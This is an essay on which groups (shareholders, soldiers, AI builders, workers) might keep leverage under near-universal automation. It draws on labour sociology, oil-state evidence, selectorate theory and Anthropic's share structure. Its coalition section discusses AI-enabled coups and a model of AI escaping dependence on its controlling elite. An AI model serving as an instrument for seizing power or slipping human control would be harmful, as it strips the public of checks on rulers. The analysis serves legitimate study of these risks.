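# Which groups of people might keep leverage if AI could do nearly all work

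## What leverage is and why automation might remove it

Near-universal automation means that AI and robots can do almost every job as well as people and at lower cost. Employers and governments today depend on large numbers of people for work, tax revenue and military service. Those people have leverage because they can sometimes get what they want by withholding these things. If machines supplied them instead, most people would lose this leverage along with their wages. Some groups might keep it longer: owners of AI shares, land, energy and computing hardware, workers whose customers want a human or whose jobs legally require one, soldiers and police, and the people who build AI. A holdout group is one that keeps leverage when most others have lost theirs.

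Leverage is the ability to win concessions by withholding something the other side cannot easily replace, go without or take by force. Leverage is always held over someone in particular, so a nurse may have a good deal of it over a hospital and none over an army. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship will carry out its will despite resistance, and Reuss (2020) notes in *Power of Capital* that power in this sense exists only in relation to other actors.

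Having an income does not by itself give someone leverage. A pensioner can live comfortably on state payments and have nothing to withhold that the state would miss. Wealth gives leverage only where the owner can hold an asset back and the other side can neither seize it nor buy the same thing elsewhere. Legal rights depend on the courts and officials who enforce them, although some, such as the right to strike, make withholding easier. Popularity gives limited leverage. Veterans enjoy public affection in many countries, but they have already given the service the state wanted from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people stay rich through shares, redistribution or a basic income and still lose their say in how the economy runs.

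### A ceiling on what a group can win

Suppose a group supplies something worth *c* a month to the other side, over and above what the other side pays for it. Replacing the supply would take *T* months (the time to replace) and a one-off cost of *K*. If the group stops and the other side refuses every demand, the refusal costs *cT* in lost value plus *K*. An opponent who counts costs will never concede more than that in total. If the opponent can coerce the group at some lower cost *F*, then *F* is the limit:

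maximum concession = the lower of (*cT* + *K*) and *F*

Suppose a port has 200 crane operators whose work is worth $5 million a month to the port company beyond their wages. Automatic cranes would take 18 months to install and cost $40 million. The ceiling on what the operators can get by threatening to stop work is 5 × 18 + 40 = $130 million, or $650,000 per operator. If an AI system could run the existing cranes after one month's fitting, at a cost of $2 million, the ceiling would fall to $7 million, or $35,000 per operator, although the cargo would be worth as much as before and the operators would be just as skilled. If the government could also force the operators back to work for $4 million in policing and delays, the ceiling would fall to $4 million, or $20,000 per operator.

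Groups usually win less than the ceiling, because members need savings to last through a stoppage and have to act together. A company that expects a stoppage can also install the new cranes while the operators are still working and avoid most of the $90 million in lost business. *K* can fall below zero if a machine costs less to run than the wages it saves. The savings then pay for the replacement, and the company has reason to switch even without a dispute. Near-universal automation puts almost every job in that position. If no substitute exists at any price, the limit is the cost of coercion or the value of the whole business, since an owner would rather close than pay more.

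### Position and organisation

Sociologists of labour distinguish two sources of workers' power. Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, calls them structural and associational. Structural power comes from workers' place in the economic system, for example when the labour market is tight or when they work at a strategic point in a key industry. Associational power comes from collective organisations such as unions, parties and works councils.

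Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labour* (2003) further divides structural power into marketplace bargaining power, which comes from scarce skills and tight labour markets, and workplace bargaining power, which comes from the damage a local stoppage does elsewhere. Selwyn (2007), in *Workers' power under global capitalism*, recounts her example of car plants, where each workshop's components go straight into assembly. A stoppage in one workshop halts the factory, and can then halt its suppliers. In terms of the ceiling, scarce skills raise *T* and *K*, while a strategic position raises *c*.

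Organisation mostly determines how much of its potential leverage a group achieves, though it can also make the group harder to coerce. Dockworkers are a standard example of workers in a strategic position, yet *The Social Foundations of Structural Power*, an ethnographic study of the Chilean dockworkers' union, concluded that the union owed its national role to years of intensive organising and lasting alliances with outsiders. The reverse problem matters more here, because automation could leave a union with all its members but nothing they could withhold. Researchers often measure workers' power by union density, the share of workers who belong to unions. *Working-class structural power, associational power, and income inequality* (2025) reports that greater power by this measure goes with lower inequality, but union density would not show the loss of leverage if members stayed in the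 union after machines took over their work.

Wright's main thesis supports the same conclusion. He argues that strong unions can benefit employers by making it easier to train workers, secure cooperation and introduce new technology. Those benefits matter only if employers want workers.

### The argument from need

Several recent works argue that automation would strip most people of structural power over firms and states alike. Put together, their argument has four premises:

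1. Firms and states serve ordinary people largely because they need their work, taxes and military service.
2. AI and robots will be able to do the work, generate the taxable income and do the fighting.
3. Competition will push firms and states to use the machines.
4. Votes, consumer choice and protest will not be enough to keep institutions serving people once the need has gone.

If all four hold, institutions drift away from most people's interests even when every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

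*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why powerful organisations have historically cared about ordinary people: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisation's hold on power through elections or revolt. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state's everyday dependence on its citizens may restrain it more than elections do, and that the effect is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it.

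Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed the research on why rulers gave up power to wider electorates. European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments wanted mass armies and higher taxes to pay for them. In the United States and Britain, owners of capital came to depend on an educated workforce in the late nineteenth century, which made mass schooling more attractive to them. Von Knebel concedes that the gains from schooling took decades and spread so widely that a single factory owner had little reason to pay for schools. His review also excluded revolutions and looked at transitions that rulers began or assisted, so its account of democracy as a bargain struck by elites partly reflects the choice of cases.

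Drago and Laine add a much older example. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and power became centralised. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and as massed infantry replaced chariots, power spread and inequality fell.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines did not remove people's leverage because they automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI could compete across nearly all cognitive work. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, made a related point in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. She said that labour is a valuable good that nobody can confiscate, and that anyone who wants to run a giant company, launch a coup or invade a country must persuade many people to cooperate. Slave owners and conscripting states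 have taken labour by force, but her argument still holds because they had to pay for guards and put up with reluctant work.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push firms and states to rely less on people, because firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that don't, and states that rely on people for defence or administration would fall behind rivals that use machines.

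The argument depends most on its premise about votes, which is also the easiest to doubt. A government that loses an election has to leave office, whatever its source of revenue, if officials, judges and soldiers enforce the result. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive in form while AI systems take over drafting laws, advising ministers and policing protests. They also argue that redistribution would shift the problem, because a state that pays everyone's income out of taxes on AI gains leverage over its citizens just as they lose leverage over it. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, described activism as the only source of leverage left to people who contribute nothing to the economy. How much leverage activism could give them depends on whose support a ruler still needs, which political scientists study with the selectorate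 model.

### The comparison with oil states

Some states, which political scientists call rentier states, already draw most of their revenue from a resource such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. Drago and Laine use them as a preview of AI's effect. A ruler with oil money gains little revenue from schools, fair courts or healthy workers, so has less reason to provide them. Oil brings in about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, by their figures, while corporate taxes brought in 11.5% for the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. They propose watching whether taxes on AI companies push ordinary states towards the oil-state pattern. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and still takes some people to extract.

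The two most vivid cases in *The Intelligence Curse* are the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite vast mineral deposits, and Norway, whose oil fund holds more than $300,000 per inhabitant. A reader commented that the two countries differ in too many other ways to prove much about institutions. The objection is fair, but a better-matched pair exists.

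*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly over $8,000 per head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years, and most people stayed in abject poverty.

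Eibl and Hertog trace the difference to organised threats. They expect rulers with oil to keep the money for a narrow circle unless a mass movement tries to take over the central government. Oil money then lets the ruler pay for both soldiers and public services, so buying off the movement's supporters costs relatively little. Separatists do not have this effect, because better clinics rarely satisfy a demand for self-rule. In a statistical test across many countries, oil states that faced such a movement had secondary-school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than oil states that did not. The results for primary schools were mixed.

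So the oil comparison supports a narrower claim than writers on AI sometimes make. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's mortality figures. Researchers also dispute the average effect of oil. Eibl and Hertog point out that most studies that find harm compare oil states with countries of equal GDP per head, even though oil itself inflates GDP. A few studies that avoid this problem find that resources improve health and education.

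Omanis did have leverage in the 1970s, but little of it came from their work. They could withhold obedience, and the cost of suppressing an organised movement (*F* in the formula) determined how much the ruler had to concede. Drago and Laine accept this finding but doubt that it would hold in a world with advanced AI. They argue that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later, and that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would make revolts easier to detect and defeat. Von Knebel suggests that autonomous weapons might spread to groups outside the state, which would raise the cost of repression again but make the public less safe. He also suggests that autocracies which provide basic services, as the Gulf states do, might be the most stable of all.

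### Institutions, partial automation and resistance

Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it remained one afterward. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) expects elections to provide similar protection in rich democracies, because politicians competing for votes have a reason to respond to people AI has harmed.

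Drago and Laine reply that culture and law change slowly, but that material incentives outweigh them in the long run. Their main evidence is the historian Ian Morris's account of how values changed between foraging, farming and industrial societies. Those changes took many generations, so the evidence is compatible with rights lasting a century after workers are no longer needed. Research that von Knebel cites gives more reason to worry about the short run. Wealth makes a country less likely to start sliding towards autocracy but doesn't protect it once the slide has begun, and only about a fifth of democracies that start sliding avoid breakdown.

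Automation might also stop before machines replace everyone. In 2021 Boix thought full automation less probable than "quasi-automation", in which machines replace everyone except very highly skilled workers. The order in which jobs would be automated now looks less certain. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that a shortage of robots could for a time favour manual workers over office workers. People who are still needed could earn a lot before automation is complete. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise during the early stages and collapse shortly before the last tasks are automated. High pay during such a period would therefore be poor evidence of lasting leverage.

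Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. He argues that they describe the feedback that speeds the process up but ignore the feedback that would slow it, such as political mobilisation by people who see the change coming. The ceiling gives this objection some force, since workers can gain the most from a strike before their replacement is ready. It also limits how long they can wait. Crane operators who hold off until the AI system is on sale have $7 million to bargain over instead of $130 million.

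### Allies and three tests

Groups that lost their trades to earlier machines could seek help from people whose work machines had not replaced. In Boix's history of the last two centuries, each wave of technology made a different kind of labour central to production. Unskilled factory hands replaced artisans, semi-skilled and skilled workers then replaced the unskilled, and later employers most wanted the highly educated. Some workers could therefore always withhold labour that employers needed, and unions, parties and families tied many of them to the people who had lost out. But help could be slow to arrive, and living standards in the new industrial towns declined until the last decades of the nineteenth century.

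Employers who escaped one disruptive workforce tended to create another. When car makers moved production away from militant plants in the United States, first to Western Europe and then to Brazil, South Africa and South Korea, the new workers soon learned to stop the line too. Selwyn reports that real industrial wages in São Paulo rose by an average of 10% a year from 1985 to 1989, despite rising unemployment. A factory that moves abroad still has to hire people there, but a fully automated one hires almost nobody. Under near-universal automation, workers in other industries who might have struck in sympathy would be losing their own positions at about the same time, so the only allies with anything left to withhold would be the holdout groups.

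Whether a holdout group could help anyone else depends on its size, its durability and its willingness to ally with outsiders. Size includes both the members and the people they support, and it matters because a small group can grow rich while everyone around it stays powerless. In the port example, the full $130 million shared among ten million people would come to $13 each. Durability is how long the group stays slow to replace and hard to coerce. Willingness to ally is whether members would use their leverage to win concessions for outsiders when they could take higher pay or more security for themselves.

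## How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory is a model of how leaders keep power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office and that none can do so alone. The winning coalition, of size *W*, is the group of supporters a leader must keep satisfied to stay in power. The selectorate, of size *S*, is everyone with some formal or practical chance of being in that coalition.

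Under a directly elected president, the selectorate is nearly all adults and the winning coalition is about half of them. A prime minister in a British-style parliament needs half the voters in half the districts, or about a quarter of the selectorate. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but Saddam depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan.

Leaders reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and inflated contracts, and with public goods, such as fair courts and national defence, which benefit everyone. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader with $1,000, who can either divide it among supporters or spend it on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. Ten supporters would rather split the money, because they would get $100 each.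 A hundred supporters would get only $10 each, so they prefer the public good. Once there are more than 50 supporters, the public good is worth more to each of them than a share of the money, and choosing it also benefits everyone else in the country.

### What a supporter costs

The model is easiest to follow without public goods. In each period a ruler has revenue *R*, pays each of *W* supporters an amount *v*, and keeps the rest. A challenger then tries to lure supporters away. He can offer his coalition the entire revenue for one period, or *R*/*W* each. He cannot credibly promise them anything after that, because once in office he will choose the people he likes best from the whole selectorate of *S* people. A defector's chance of being among them is *W*/*S*.

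Let *d* be the discount factor, so that a dollar next period is worth *d* dollars now. A supporter who stays loyal receives *v* in every period, which is worth

*v* + *dv* + *d*²*v* + … = *v*/(1 − *d*)

A supporter who defects receives the challenger's one-off payment and then has a *W*/*S* chance of the normal payment in later periods:

*R*/*W* + (*W*/*S*) × *dv*/(1 − *d*)

The ruler pays just enough to make the two equal. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) and collecting the terms in *v* gives

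*v* = (*R*/*W*) × (1 − *d*)/(1 − *dW*/*S*)

With *R* = 100 and *d* = 0.9, the formula gives these results:

| Coalition (*W*) | Selectorate (*S*) | Total cost, % of revenue | Payment to each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 18.2 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10.1 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 20 | 18.2 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A ruler with a coalition of 10 spends little more than half as much as one with a coalition of 500, yet pays each member about 28 times as much. Members of the small coalition are loyal because they have a lot to lose and only a 1% chance of getting it back under someone else. The challenger offers them 10 each, about ten times what the ruler pays, and they still gain nothing by accepting.

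A ruler must pay impatient supporters more. If *d* falls to 0.5, the cost of keeping ten supporters out of a selectorate of 1,000 rises from 10% of revenue to 50%, because supporters value the challenger's immediate payment more relative to the steady income the ruler promises.

### What the full model adds

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, leaders can choose any mix of private and public goods. A defector whom the new ruler drops still benefits from public goods such as the courts and the army, so exclusion hurts less and loyalty weakens. Larger coalitions therefore push leaders to spend more in total and put more of it into public goods. In the model, each member of the selectorate also likes some leaders more than others, which explains why a new ruler would reshuffle the coalition. The results above apply when the coalition is no more than about half the selectorate.

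In the full model, leaders prefer a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate. People outside the coalition want it to grow, because they receive only public goods. Coalition members want a smaller selectorate, which would make them harder to replace. They lose private rewards when a small coalition expands, but they can gain from the growth of a large one, because most of their benefits already come from public goods.

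Leopold II, who ruled Belgium and the Congo at the same time, is a popular illustration. During his reign, Belgium extended the vote, gave workers the right to strike and restricted child labour. In the Congo, he relied on a small armed force and extracted rubber through forced labour and terror. The contrast fits the theory, but coalition size was not the only difference. Leopold had to share power with a parliament in Belgium, and he ruled the Congo as a foreign conqueror.

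### Revenue that needs no workers

In the basic model, citizens outside the coalition cannot overthrow the leader. *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2010) adds the threat of mass revolt and examines leaders with "free resources", which are revenues such as oil income or foreign aid that hardly depend on citizens' work.

A leader who fears a revolt can provide more public goods, which gives people less reason to rebel, or restrict the goods they need in order to organise, such as a free press, freedom of assembly and easy communication. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these coordination goods. Restricting them costs a government that relies on taxes a lot of revenue, because people use the same freedoms to trade and work productively. A government that relies on oil can censor the press and lose little revenue. Leaders with small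 coalitions and revenue that doesn't depend on their people's work should therefore tend to choose restriction.

The data mostly fit the theory. For leaders with small coalitions, extra non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP was associated with about half the risk of losing office. The same amount of oil revenue was associated with about a 20% lower risk, but the estimates for oil and aid were not statistically significant when both were in the same test. Where protest was growing, small-coalition countries without free resources tended to widen their coalitions over the next three years, while those with plenty tended to narrow them.

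Leaders can foresee and prevent many protests, which makes the effect of protest hard to measure. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore also looked at earthquakes, which no leader can prevent. A serious earthquake increased protest in countries with the smallest coalitions, and moving one step up a three-step scale of press freedom increased it slightly more. A ruler who wants to avoid protest therefore has good reason to control the press.

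These findings are consistent with the case of Oman, whose ruler used oil money to provide schools and clinics after an organised revolt. A ruler can pay for clinics and still restrict the press, and clinics do much less than a free press to help opponents organise.

If AI did nearly all work, most government revenue would not depend on the public's labor. When a government shuts down the internet to stop a demonstration today, it also disrupts shops, banks and offices. If machines did the work and communicated over separate networks, cutting off the public would cost the treasury much less. Free speech would then lose some of the indirect protection it gets from the government's need for a productive workforce.

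Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that in large-coalition countries, free resources had no detectable effect on leaders' survival and little effect on later coalition size. This is encouraging for established democracies, but their governments still relied on human officials, soldiers and police, so the result cannot show what would happen if machines replaced those people too.

### How good the evidence is

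Governments don't publish the size of their winning coalitions, so the 2003 book estimated it. It gave each country one point each for a non-military government, a chief executive who did not inherit office or win a rigged, unopposed election, open recruitment to that office, and competitive parties. *W* could therefore take only five values. *S* could take three, depending on how the country chose its legislature. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used the same measures in 2010.

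Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious error in the book's statistics. Large coalitions and democracy usually occur together, so the book's analysis was meant to separate their effects. But it controlled only for the part of democracy that *W* and *S* could not predict, rather than for democracy itself. The estimated effect of coalition size therefore included everything the two had in common, exactly as if democracy had been left out.

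When Clarke and Stone corrected the error, 33 of 70 results no longer supported the theory. Of these, 28 lost statistical significance and five became significant in the opposite direction. Larger coalitions had appeared to raise government spending, for instance, but in the corrected test they lowered it. The book had also estimated that having the largest coalition rather than the smallest added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too high.

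The theory's creators conceded the error but defended the theory. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) ran new tests that controlled directly for other elements of democracy. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than those other elements did. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) replaced the crude index with one built from the V-Dem project's data on political institutions.

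The link between larger coalitions and better public services therefore has reasonable support, but the theory is weaker for dictatorships, the closest model for a ruler who needs hardly anyone. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015) calls the theory a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule. It argues that membership in the selectorate or the coalition is often unclear when no formal rules govern the transfer of power.

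In the equilibrium that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, the incumbent always survives. But *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. The basic model also leaves out methods of control that this survey covers, including propaganda, censorship, election fraud and purges. Dictators who promote loyal but incompetent subordinates also end up poorly informed, and may misjudge how much their supporters want.

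Ideology enters the model only as part of supporters' personal liking for a leader, which the authors assume to be very small. This makes it hard to explain why the Soviet Union, which had a small ruling group, provided free health care and higher education. The model also leaves out the independent influence of law. A general may refuse an illegal order because he thinks it wrong, or because he expects a court to punish him later, and neither reason depends on what a challenger offers. The basic model also has no organised opposition. The 2010 version adds mass revolt, but not parties or unions that can negotiate with the ruler and maintain an agreement for years.

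### Who would still be in the coalition

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators would no longer need a coalition if AI that followed their commands could perform the key functions of the state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that the danger is greatest in the military, where robots and drones could obey a single person.

If machines did the administration, production and policing, a ruler would no longer need the support of most clerks, workers and police officers. The ruler would still need anyone who could change whom the machines obey, such as the engineers who update them or the officials who hold their access codes. The ruler would also need whoever supplied chips, electricity and spare parts, including foreign governments, as long as those supplies were hard to seize or replace. The ruler would need the support of judges, legislators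 and voters only if the people or machines with the weapons followed their decisions.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds the companies that run the AI. He suggests they could punish whole countries by cutting off access to critical applications, in effect a national strike. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) looks at leverage over the AI itself. In its model, a small elite that controls computing and its supply chain stays better off than before AI until the AI can do almost entirely without that elite. This holds even if the AI does not share the elite's goals. The rest of the population has no such protection.

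The simplified formula suggests how much a ruler would save by removing the last few supporters. Cutting the coalition from ten people to one saves less than 0.1% of revenue, because the remaining supporter can demand nearly as much as all ten did. Removing that last supporter saves the remaining 10%. The formula overstates the last supporter's bargaining power because it assumes that a challenger is always available and can offer that person the entire revenue.

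The period before machines can replace a ruler's supporters could be dangerous for the ruler. Suppose ten police commanders expect a 50% chance each year that machines will take over their jobs, whoever is in power, and that they will get nothing afterwards. Future pay is worth half as much to them, so *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the cost of keeping them loyal rises from 10% of revenue to about 55%. The ruler could avoid this by promising generous pensions, but only if the commanders believed the payments would continue once they were no longer needed.

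*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI would make authoritarian states less secure, even in the long run. It reasons that AI agents could not be loyal in the human sense, because they lack the feelings that lead human officials to obey or to fear punishment. It adds that automation would create many redundant and angry citizens. But a ruler does not need machines to feel loyal if they reliably follow orders. If they don't, the ruler needs people to supervise them, and those supervisors join the coalition the ruler depends on. Angry citizens have leverage only if they are hard to suppress.

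### Needed as a group, replaceable as individuals

A ruler may need a group and still be able to replace any one of its members. Suppose the state needs ten technicians to maintain its security robots. If a thousand people could do the job, the formula gives each technician 1.01. If only twenty could, it gives each 1.82. AI could make even the remaining jobs less secure by helping less experienced people do them, which would enlarge the selectorate.

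The port operators in the earlier example had leverage only as a group. A single operator who walked out would have had almost none, since the company could hire a replacement. Selectorate theory describes supporters in that weaker position, each deciding alone whether to defect. If the ten technicians could act together, they could threaten to stop the robots and demand far more than the formula gives them.

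Rulers try to keep their supporters from acting together, but those who manage it may win limits on the ruler's power as well as money. Egorov and Sonin describe a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which lieutenants cannot trust a leader's promises of future reward unless he accepts constitutional restrictions, and they support him only while he observes those restrictions.

New technology can also give a ruler a different set of supporters to choose from. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) suggests that China's AI industry may be producing an elite whose success depends on Xi Jinping, which would leave him freer to ignore the established elite. One of Xi's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state has disciplined more independent technology entrepreneurs. Kaire cautions that nobody yet knows how far this has gone.

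Supporters whom a ruler cannot easily replace may use their leverage against everyone else. Kaire found that about half of all autocracies became more repressive after opening their economies. He argues that rulers with strong elites cracked down on outsiders to reassure insiders who feared losing influence. In Mexico, presidents compensated the ruling party's elite for accepting economic reforms by repressing an opposition they had long tolerated.

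## Shareholders and pension funds

If machines did nearly all work, most of the income that now goes to wages would go to whoever owned the machines. Shareholders are therefore obvious candidates to keep leverage. But a share can carry a claim on profits (an income right), a say in how the company is run (a control right), or both, and several of the leading AI companies have sold one right without the other.

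### Why capital's share of income could approach the whole

Capital's share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and companies. Whether it rises as machines multiply depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily firms can use machines in place of workers. When the elasticity is below one, firms can't easily replace workers, so extra machines make workers more valuable. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there are too few people to use them.

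Suppose an economy has 100 workers (*L*) and a growing number of machines (*K*), and that 100 machines would earn half of all income. The elasticity then determines what share the machines' owners receive as the machines multiply:

| Machines | Elasticity 0.5: output = 2*KL*/(*K* + *L*) | Elasticity 1: output = √(*KL*) | Perfect substitutes: output = *K* + *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
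| 900 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 9,900 | 1% | 50% | 99% |

When machines can do exactly what workers do, labour's share of income can collapse even if wages do not fall. If 100 workers still produce one unit each, but machines raise total output to 10,000 units, the workers produce only 1% of the total.

Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates put the elasticity well below one, which helps explain why owners of capital did not take an ever-larger share in the past. Those estimates come from economies where machines needed people to run them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cautions that economists still dispute the figure and that it may not be stable.

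Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen if computers could do every kind of work and computing power kept growing. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which the economy can grow without. Machines eventually take over every bottleneck, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back everything else. A worker is then worth at most the computing power that would replace them. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

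*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the total computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to do what all the workers do, and *A* is the output from each unit. Labour's share is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which approaches zero as *Q* grows. Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than before AI, but almost all income would go to the owners of computing power.

His figures also suggest how far off that limit could be. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all existing computers. Computing power would therefore have to double another 16 to 23 times to match eight billion brains. Far fewer doublings could be enough, since an AI system may need much less computation than a brain to do the same job.

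### When workers would keep a share

The result changes if people remain essential to something. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy in which mental and physical work combine with an elasticity of one, and machines can never do one essential physical task. Labour's share of income then settles at a fixed level, however much computing power there is. If physical work accounts for 30% of income, workers keep 30%. This might be possible under near-universal automation, though full automation rules it out by definition.

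Customers might also insist that people do some of the work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) models consumers who get satisfaction of 10(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ) from K units of machine-made goods and 1 − *e*⁻ᴸ from L units of human performances and services. The most satisfaction they can get from machine-made goods is ten times the most they can get from people, but each extra unit of either adds less than the last. A consumer with one unit of human services spends about 9% of their income on people when they have one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when they have five, and 99% when they have ten.

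Forethought expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero. Human work would compete for spending with other scarce things, such as natural beaches, and with weapons, which countries might never stop wanting more of. Time at a concert would also be time away from much better machine-made entertainment. Even if labour's share stayed high, a few star performers could receive most of it.

A high capital share of income would not necessarily enrich the shareholders of AI companies. In Restrepo's model, the income goes to the owners of computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents much of the computing power it uses. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Competition between AI companies could also shift much of the profit to their suppliers or customers.

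### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 separated income from control unusually clearly. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, which comes to about $94 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator before the sale, set out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Claim on profits |
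|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

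Holders of the general vote decide on shareholder proposals and elect three of the seven directors. The trust, a body of up to five people with no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. According to Zinner, the final prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, before the sale of some extra shares diluted both slightly. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the company but have no general vote.

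The founders' 50.1% of the votes does not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, and they have pledged to give away 80% of that stake. If they keep the pledge, they could own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

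### Counting the votes that matter

A shareholder's percentage of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. *De Facto Control* (2017) gives the example of a company whose three owners hold 34%, 34% and 32% of the votes, and whose rules require 67% to pass a motion. The two larger owners can reach 67% only with each other, so the third is what game theorists call a dummy, a voter whose vote never affects the result.

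*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes the Shapley–Shubik index as the standard measure of voting power. If voters join a coalition one at a time, one of them turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one. A voter's index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that voter does so.

Suppose two investors held all of Anthropic's Class A votes, one with 30% of the total vote and the other with 19.9%. The founders and the two investors could join a coalition in six orders. The founders' vote is decisive in all six, because the investors reach only 49.9% without them and the founders pass 50% by themselves. The founders' index is therefore 1 and each investor's is 0. The founders' index would still be 1 if the 49.9% were split among a million people or voted as a block by one pension fund.

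A slightly smaller share of the vote could greatly reduce the founders' power, depending on who held the rest. If the founders had 49% and two investors had 26% and 25%, any two of the three could win together, and each would have an index of one third. If thousands of small investors shared the 51% instead, the founders' index would be about 0.96. The small investors could outvote the founders only if almost all of them voted the same way.

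Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome", however they vote. But Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would let the other shareholders decide. The founders also lose their share of the vote after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven at the company.

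Even then, ordinary shareholders would not control the board. The trust's right to elect a majority does not expire, and existing trustees choose new trustees. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would also begin serving staggered three-year terms, so in any one year shareholders could replace only some of the directors they elect.

The trust could be less secure than its four seats suggest. Anthropic said when it first described the trust that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such rule in the charter that applied shortly before the listing and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust.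 On that reading, the founders could help remove a check on themselves, but outside shareholders could not remove it alone.

### What investors can still withhold

Investors have the most leverage before they hand over their money. According to Zinner, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a private sale alongside it. A buyer who later regrets the purchase can sell to another investor, but the company keeps the cash. Heavy selling would still hurt the company by lowering its share price, which makes it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares.

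With $900 billion in commitments, Anthropic may well need investors again, but an AI company that could pay for its own growth would not need them. In terms of the ceiling on concessions, *c* would then shrink towards zero just as the shares became most valuable. Large suppliers that own shares also have leverage through their contracts.

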